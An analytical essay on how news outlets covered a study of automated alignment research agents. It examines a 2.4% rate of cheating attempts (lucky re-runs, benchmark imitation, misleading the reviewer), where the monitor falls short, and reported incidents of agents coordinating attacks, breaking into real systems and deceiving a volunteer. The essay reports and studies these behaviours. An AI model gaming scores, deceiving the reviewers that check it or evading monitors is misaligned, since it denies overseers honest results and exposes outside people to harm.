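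Imitating a benchmark is more serious, because it can raise a model's score without making the model behave better. Misdescribing a plan is worse, because the system depends on honest write-ups. Excluding the re-runs leaves 13 attempts, or 0.8% of all methods. Some of the re-runs may also have involved imitation or a false description, so the number of attempts with either could be as high as 18, or 1.1%.

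Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. The monitor also checked for much worse behaviour, such as reading the held-out data, altering the scoring program or making up results, but Chen and colleagues describe no confirmed case of it.

Excluding the 39 attempts may not have removed all their influence. The monitor read the records only after each run ended, so other agents could already have seen a cheating agent's score and code on the shared forum and built on them. The effect was probably small, because the winning methods also did well on tests that no agent had seen.

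### What the 2.4% covers

The study's charts give different totals for the number of methods. One chart shows every method in the ten main searches, and its counts add up to 1,660. Another sorts the methods by training technique, and its counts add up to 1,601. Most of the difference of 59 is in power seeking, which has 162 methods in the first chart and 125 in the second. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it hardly affects the result. The 39 methods that involved cheating are 2.4% of 1,601 and 2.3% of 1,660. Even if all 59 missing methods had also involved cheating, which is very unlikely, the share would be 5.9%.

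A larger gap is that the 1,601 methods come only from the main searches. Chen and colleagues had three teams propose another 1,188 methods in a side experiment on jailbreaks, and the week-long searches on larger models produced 567 scored models. The study gives no cheating figures for these experiments, or for the one in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8. The last omission matters most because that experiment is the closest to how an AI company might use such an agent.

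The New Stack's headline presented the 2.4% as a share of time. Each method came from its own session, and the monitor flagged a whole session for even one dishonest step. An agent could have spent a minute cheating and hours on legitimate work, so the share of time was probably well below 2.4%.

For a whole search, however, the figure is less reassuring than it looks. An average search had about 160 methods, which means about four confirmed attempts. If every method had an independent 2.4% chance of involving cheating, the chance of at least one attempt in a search would be

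1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.98

Chen and colleagues don't break down the real attempts by failure, so the attempts may have clustered in a few searches. Still, anyone who runs a search of this size should expect some cheating.

### How much could the monitor have missed?

The 39 are the cases the monitor caught. Claude Sonnet 5 first read the record of each session in pieces, including the agent's written reasoning, and scored each piece for suspicion from 1 to 5. A 3 could mean that the agent had considered a shortcut and rejected it. A 4 meant a clear attempt to cheat, even if something blocked it or the agent later gave up, and a 5 meant the agent had carried it out. If any piece scored 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the full session to confirm the finding. Anthropic mentions only Opus 4.8 on its public page.

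The count includes failed attempts, which supports the headline's words "tried to cheat". Opus 4.8 reviewed only the sessions that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so it could clear those sessions but could not catch any cheating that Sonnet 5 had missed.

Opus 4.8 was also the model behind the research agents, so it may have shared their blind spots, a risk that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also raises. If an agent justified a questionable shortcut in its reasoning, another copy of the same model might accept that justification when judging the work. Sonnet 5 did the first reading, which helps a little, but it is also a Claude model.

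Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much cheating the monitor misses. If it caught only half, the true share would be about 4.9%. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. The argument is plausible for this model. The reviewer that approved methods before training judged only the code and the write-up, whereas the later monitor could also read the agent's reasoning. But the argument depends on agents continuing to write down their plans, which Anthropic warns future models may not do. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection".

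A count also depends on which records it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The scan had missed a set of relevant records, and Anthropic found a fourth case when it reviewed them in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

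Having people read the records would not completely solve the problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that researchers often form wrong or biased impressions from such records. One run can leave a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon. The agents in those projects also sometimes cheated "brazenly" when told to raise a score, and the researchers found it hard to predict when this would happen.

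### The cheating from earlier work

On its public page, Anthropic introduces the monitor with a different example of cheating. It had recently learned that Claude could extract the answers to a test from a remote server and cherry-pick results. The next sentence gives the 39 cases and the 2.4%, so a reader could easily think the example describes those cases.

Anthropic doesn't name the source of the example, but it was probably the April study. Chen and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues as evidence that research agents are prone to cheating. Cherry-picking fits the re-runs in the August study fairly well. Extracting answers doesn't match any of the three groups, and it would have been harder for the August agents because the evaluator returned only overall scores.

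A journalist who wrote that the agents stole the answers would make the August cheating sound much worse than it was, because stealing answers is more serious than hoping for a lucky score. The New Stack's headline, which Four Signals reproduced, avoids this mistake by giving the percentage without describing the behaviour.

### A summer of "rogue" agents

The study came out when misbehaving agents were already a major story. Newport complains in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that tales of agents "going rogue" had dominated technology news that summer. The coverage began in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test.

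METR later investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them had worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and worked out a general method of cheating on any task in the test. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped from their test environments, and had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks.

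Claude was soon in the news for similar reasons. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins described above. They happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. On 4 August, UK AISI reported on a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to approve malicious code for a public software project. Stokel-Walker covered the UK tests for Scientific American in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, under an on-page headline about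 agents that "went 'rogue' again".

The stories continued after the study. On 31 August, around the time of The New Stack's article, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which it blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. TechSpot published *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) two days later.

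This background gave editors an obvious reason to put cheating in a headline about Claude, but the incidents were of very different kinds. In the August study, the agents broke the rules of an experiment, and Chen and colleagues report no harm to anyone outside it.

A rate alone is also a poor measure of importance. TechSpot reports that the three break-ins disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about 0.004%. The cheating rate in the August study was more than 500 times as high, yet the break-ins were far more serious.

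In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, published on the technology site Techdirt, Glyn Moody (2026) calls “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good clickbait but hides important issues. Yet he describes the agents in the Hugging Face attack as pressing one another to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and admits that it is hard to see what other words would fit.

His objection is weaker against "cheat", the word in The New Stack's headline. That word is also borrowed from human behaviour, but the study's monitor worked from a written list of forbidden acts, so other people can apply the same definition. "Rogue" suggests that an agent has escaped human control, which did not happen here.

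### Should the cheating have led the story?

The best argument for leading with the cheating is that reward hacking was one of the ten failures the agents were supposed to correct, and an agent that re-runs a model for a luckier score is itself reward hacking. People who would hand alignment research over to agents need to know whether the agents have the faults they are correcting.

Chen and colleagues list reward hacking by the automated researcher as one of three ways this kind of work could fail. They warn that an agent more intent on reward could manipulate evaluations or tamper with the scoring. They suggest testing monitors against simulated misaligned agents, and training research agents so that their reasoning reveals more of what they are doing.

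Minor cheating may also be a sign of worse behavior, as argued in a report that Cawley (2026) covers in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The same report found that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The 2.4% comes from one experiment with agents built on Opus 4.8, and newer agents may well do better.

The case against the headline is that two-thirds of the attempts were re-runs, and the researchers excluded every attempt they caught. A story that opened with the cheating could make readers think the agents had faked their results, but the main findings don't depend on any of the 39 attempts. Human researchers also sometimes re-run an experiment and report the better result, and the study did not measure how often people would do so under the same pressure to raise a score.

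The New Stack's headline was reasonable because it put the corrections first and the cheating second. Begeek's decision to leave the cheating out is harder to defend, since its article was about AI taking over the work of researchers. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer were the most newsworthy part, though they make up only 0.5% of the methods. They are direct evidence that an agent assigned to make other models honest will sometimes deceive the system that checks its work. Readers can't see them in a headline figure made up mostly of re-runs.

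## Why did one paper produce such different stories?

Reporters could learn about the study from the paper or from Anthropic's public page, and the two differ even in what they call the AI that did the research. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues write about "automated alignment researchers" and never mention Claude. On the public page, Anthropic makes Claude the subject of almost every finding, saying that Claude trained the models, found the fixes and outscored the people. The New Stack's headline and Clubic's opening name Claude. Begeek never does, and it uses terms closer to the paper's, such as "the system" and "AAR".

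### From the paper to the public page

Anthropic's page mostly follows the paper's order. Chen and colleagues had already put the comparison with human researchers in their abstract and first figure, so Anthropic did not make it more prominent. Anthropic did move the test on Claude Opus 4.8 ahead of the description of the agents' methods.

The abstract mentions the 28 researchers but not that test or the 39 attempts to cheat, so a reporter who read no further would have missed both. They are the last two items in a list of contributions at the end of the introduction, but each has its own heading on the page.

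| Subject | Paper | Public page |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the ten failures | The best methods "significantly reduce" them | Claude "found fixes" for all ten |
| What may soon be practical | Automating alignment research "on well-characterized failures" | "automated alignment post-training" |
| Test on Opus 4.8 | "an early study" that "does not directly apply to overall alignment" | Scores "nearly matching those of our production models" |
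| Comparison with people | "one-shot ideas" against the best of about 150 scored methods | People "couldn't iterate on their submissions" |
| Cheating | Three kinds, excluded from the results | 39 attempts, introduced by an example of a different kind |

The second row matters most. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that somebody has already defined and measured. Anthropic drops that limit from the matching sentence, although it says one paragraph earlier that the failures were narrow and that some failures have no benchmark.

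In the paper's introduction, Chen and colleagues write that they excluded the cheating attempts they detected. Anthropic doesn't mention this on the page, so someone who read only the page couldn't tell whether cheating had contributed to the results.

Anthropic's page on the work of Chen and colleagues is more careful than the abstract in one respect, because it has a section on the study's limits and the abstract mentions almost none. But many people first see a web page as a search result or a shared link, and the two-sentence description written for those previews leaves out the limits. It says that Claude trained models "autonomously" and found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities".

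### Which wording reached the articles

Several phrases and figures in the coverage have close matches in one document or the other.

| Article | Wording or figure | Closest match | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New Stack | "fixed all 10 alignment failures" | "For all 10 alignment failures, Claude found fixes" | Public page |
| The New Stack | "tried to cheat 2.4% of the time" | "cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%)" | Public page |
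| Begeek | "premier signal solide" (a solid first signal) | "early positive signals" | Public page |
| Begeek | Human-guided directions don't improve performance | "Human-guided research directions do not lead to stronger performance" | Paper |
| Begeek | $4 an hour against $150 | The same figures | Paper |
| 송 | A little over 2,000 training examples | "just over 2,000 training examples" | Public page |

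The New Stack could have based its headline entirely on Anthropic's page. "Fixed" is close to the page's "found fixes", and "tried to cheat" is closer to the page's "attempts" than to the paper's "cheating behaviors".

The page also explains an error in Four Signals' summary, which merged Anthropic's example of label extraction with the 2.4% in the next sentence. The summary's benchmark examples, ConfAIde and PrivaCI-Bench, are the first two of the three that Anthropic names on the page.

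Begeek's sentences about human researchers are nearly translations of two consecutive headings in the paper's results section. The headings state conclusions without the qualifications given in the text below them. Under the first heading, Chen and colleagues name two biases that favour the agents, but Begeek mentions neither.

The self-improvement framing is harder to trace. The term "recursive self-improvement" doesn't appear in the text of the public page, but the words "AI begins to build itself" link to Anthropic's June essay, which has the term in its subtitle. The sentence containing the link presents AI that builds itself as the reason safety research has to keep pace. Begeek treated this background as the "real subject" of the study, a claim that appears in neither document.

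Begeek mainly covers one of the limits that Anthropic lists at the end of the page, the dependence on good benchmarks. It leaves out the warning about unmeasured abilities and instead reports that the correction doesn't break anything else. It also leaves out the caveat about the human researchers and doesn't mention that the effect of further training wasn't tested.

송, writing for WikiTree, stayed much closer to the public page. The headline and opening are as bold as anyone's, and the first sentence describes AI improving safety without human researchers. But further down, 송 reports that the people could not improve their submissions and that Anthropic reads the comparison as evidence for collaboration. 송 also reports the 39 attempts and why Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating. So a reporter could write quite a careful story from the same page.

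### The change of title

In August, the titles of the paper, the blog post and the public page all included "Reliably". The preprint from the same month used "Well-characterized" instead, and the blog post's title later changed too. A copy of the post stored on 11 November 2026 is titled "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures", but another copy from the same address still has the August title, so the date of the change is unclear.

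The summaries changed as well, though not all at once.

| Version | Word in the title | General capability | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, 28 August | "Reliably" | "preserving" | "their methods" |
| Blog post with the August title | "Reliably" | "largely preserving" | "their methods" |
| Preprint | "Well-characterized" | "largely preserving" | "one-shot methods" |

All of the qualifications added in the later versions were already in the August paper. Chen and colleagues used "well-characterized failures" in the last sentence of the abstract and called the human proposals "one-shot ideas" in the introduction. The later versions move these limits to places where more people will see them.

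We found no public explanation for the change and no outlet that revised its story to match. In the page data for the Clubic, Begeek and WikiTree articles, each article's last-modified time is the same as its publication time.

The August title probably had little effect on the coverage, since none of the four headlines repeats "reliably". The later title might have helped more, because "well-characterized" would have prompted reporters to ask which failures the study left out.

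### Does exaggeration start in the press release?

Researchers have studied this question most closely in health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths, Boivin and colleagues compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles they described and with 668 related news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the journal article.

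| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the release contained it | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the press release did, with odds about 20 times as high for causal claims. But this was an observational study, so it can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists could each exaggerate a striking finding on their own.

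*Claims of causality in health news* (2019), by Adams, Challenger, Bratton and colleagues, reports a later trial that tested the effect directly. The researchers randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to four groups. They left one group unchanged, and in the others they matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or did both. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

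When releases were compared as randomly assigned, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence in the group the researchers had aligned with it, compared with 52% in the other group. The difference was small partly because press offices did not always keep the changes, and some of the unaltered releases were already cautious. When the researchers grouped releases by their final wording instead, the figures were 60% for aligned releases and 32% for the rest. That comparison loses much of the protection of random assignment, because press offices may have accepted the changes more readily for some kinds of study. The more cautious headlines and claims did not measurably reduce coverage.

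The change from "reduce" to "fixed" fits this pattern. Chen and colleagues wrote "reduce", Anthropic wrote "found fixes", and The New Stack used "fixed" in its headline. The unqualified claims about beating researchers fit less well, because Anthropic gave the main caveat directly after its claim. Begeek's heading about recursive self-improvement fits worst, since it goes beyond both documents. Sumner and colleagues also found this kind of exaggeration in 10% to 18% of stories whose press releases had not overstated the finding.

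Health news is only a rough guide here. The universities were describing articles in scientific journals, whereas Anthropic was describing research on its own product, in a paper it released the same day. The errors are also harder to define. Anyone who knows a study's design can check whether it supports a causal claim, but there is no agreed rule for whether "fix" is the right word when 74% of a model's safety gap remains. Sumner and colleagues also used the journal article as their standard, so their method would miss any overstatement in the article itself, which matters here because "reliably" was in the title of Anthropic's paper.

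### Deadlines, other outlets and earlier stories

Anthropic published the study on a Friday. In Paris time, Clubic's article appeared at 13:39 on Saturday, WikiTree's at 19:26 that day, and Begeek's at noon on Sunday. If Anthropic released the study on Friday morning in San Francisco, Clubic had less than 20 hours to produce its article, most of them in the evening and overnight.

A weekend deadline could explain the lack of quotes from outside experts in Begeek's article, but not the missing caveat about the human researchers, which takes a few seconds to read. Begeek also had about 16 hours longer than WikiTree, yet it left out much more.

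Copying between outlets better explains some details. Loupia and Begeek both present Chen Yueh-Han as the leader of the work without naming the other two authors. Both describe the research cycle in the same four steps, including the 30 minutes of training. Chen's name and the 30 minutes are in the paper but not in the text of the public page, so the two reporters may each have read the paper or shared another source.

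A shared mistake is stronger evidence of a common source than a shared fact. Begeek confuses ten failures with ten benchmarks, and so does the opening of 송's article, although 송 later explains that each failure had several benchmarks. The public page is clear on this point, so the error did not come from there. 송 names TechCrunch as a source, so TechCrunch's story was out well before Begeek's. Begeek may have taken its angle from TechCrunch's headline, which included "self-improving AI". Begeek also mentions the interest of "néolabs" (new AI companies) in the subject, which suggests some source besides the study. None of this proves that Begeek used TechCrunch, and both reporters could have miscounted the benchmarks independently.

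The self-improvement story was also familiar by then. Clubic's *L'IA qui crée l'IA* ("The AI that creates AI", 2026) had covered Anthropic's June essay and reported that Claude's share of Anthropic's code had risen from under 5% before February 2025 to more than 80%. An August headline about an AI that can "now" improve other AIs reads like a follow-up to that coverage. In TIME, Booth had used nearly the same phrase as Anthropic's opening, "Make AI Build Itself", three weeks before the study.

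The April study had a similar reception, so the August page can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic presented that study as a test of whether Claude could "develop, test, and analyze alignment ideas of its own". The Decoder's headline began with Claude beating human researchers, and Jack Clark wrote in Import AI about people losing their only meaningful role in the work. Two of the August angles, the win over researchers and the threat to their jobs, had therefore already appeared four months earlier. Reporters had even more reason to use them in April, when the agents reached 97% and the people 23%. However, Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his newsletter is poor evidence of how independent reporters reacted.

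The coverage of cheating changed most. Anthropic's example of stolen test labels probably comes from the April study, which would mean agents were already cheating then, but The Decoder opened its headline with their win over people. By late August, weeks of stories about agents breaking into real systems had made cheating more newsworthy, and Anthropic had given it its own heading.
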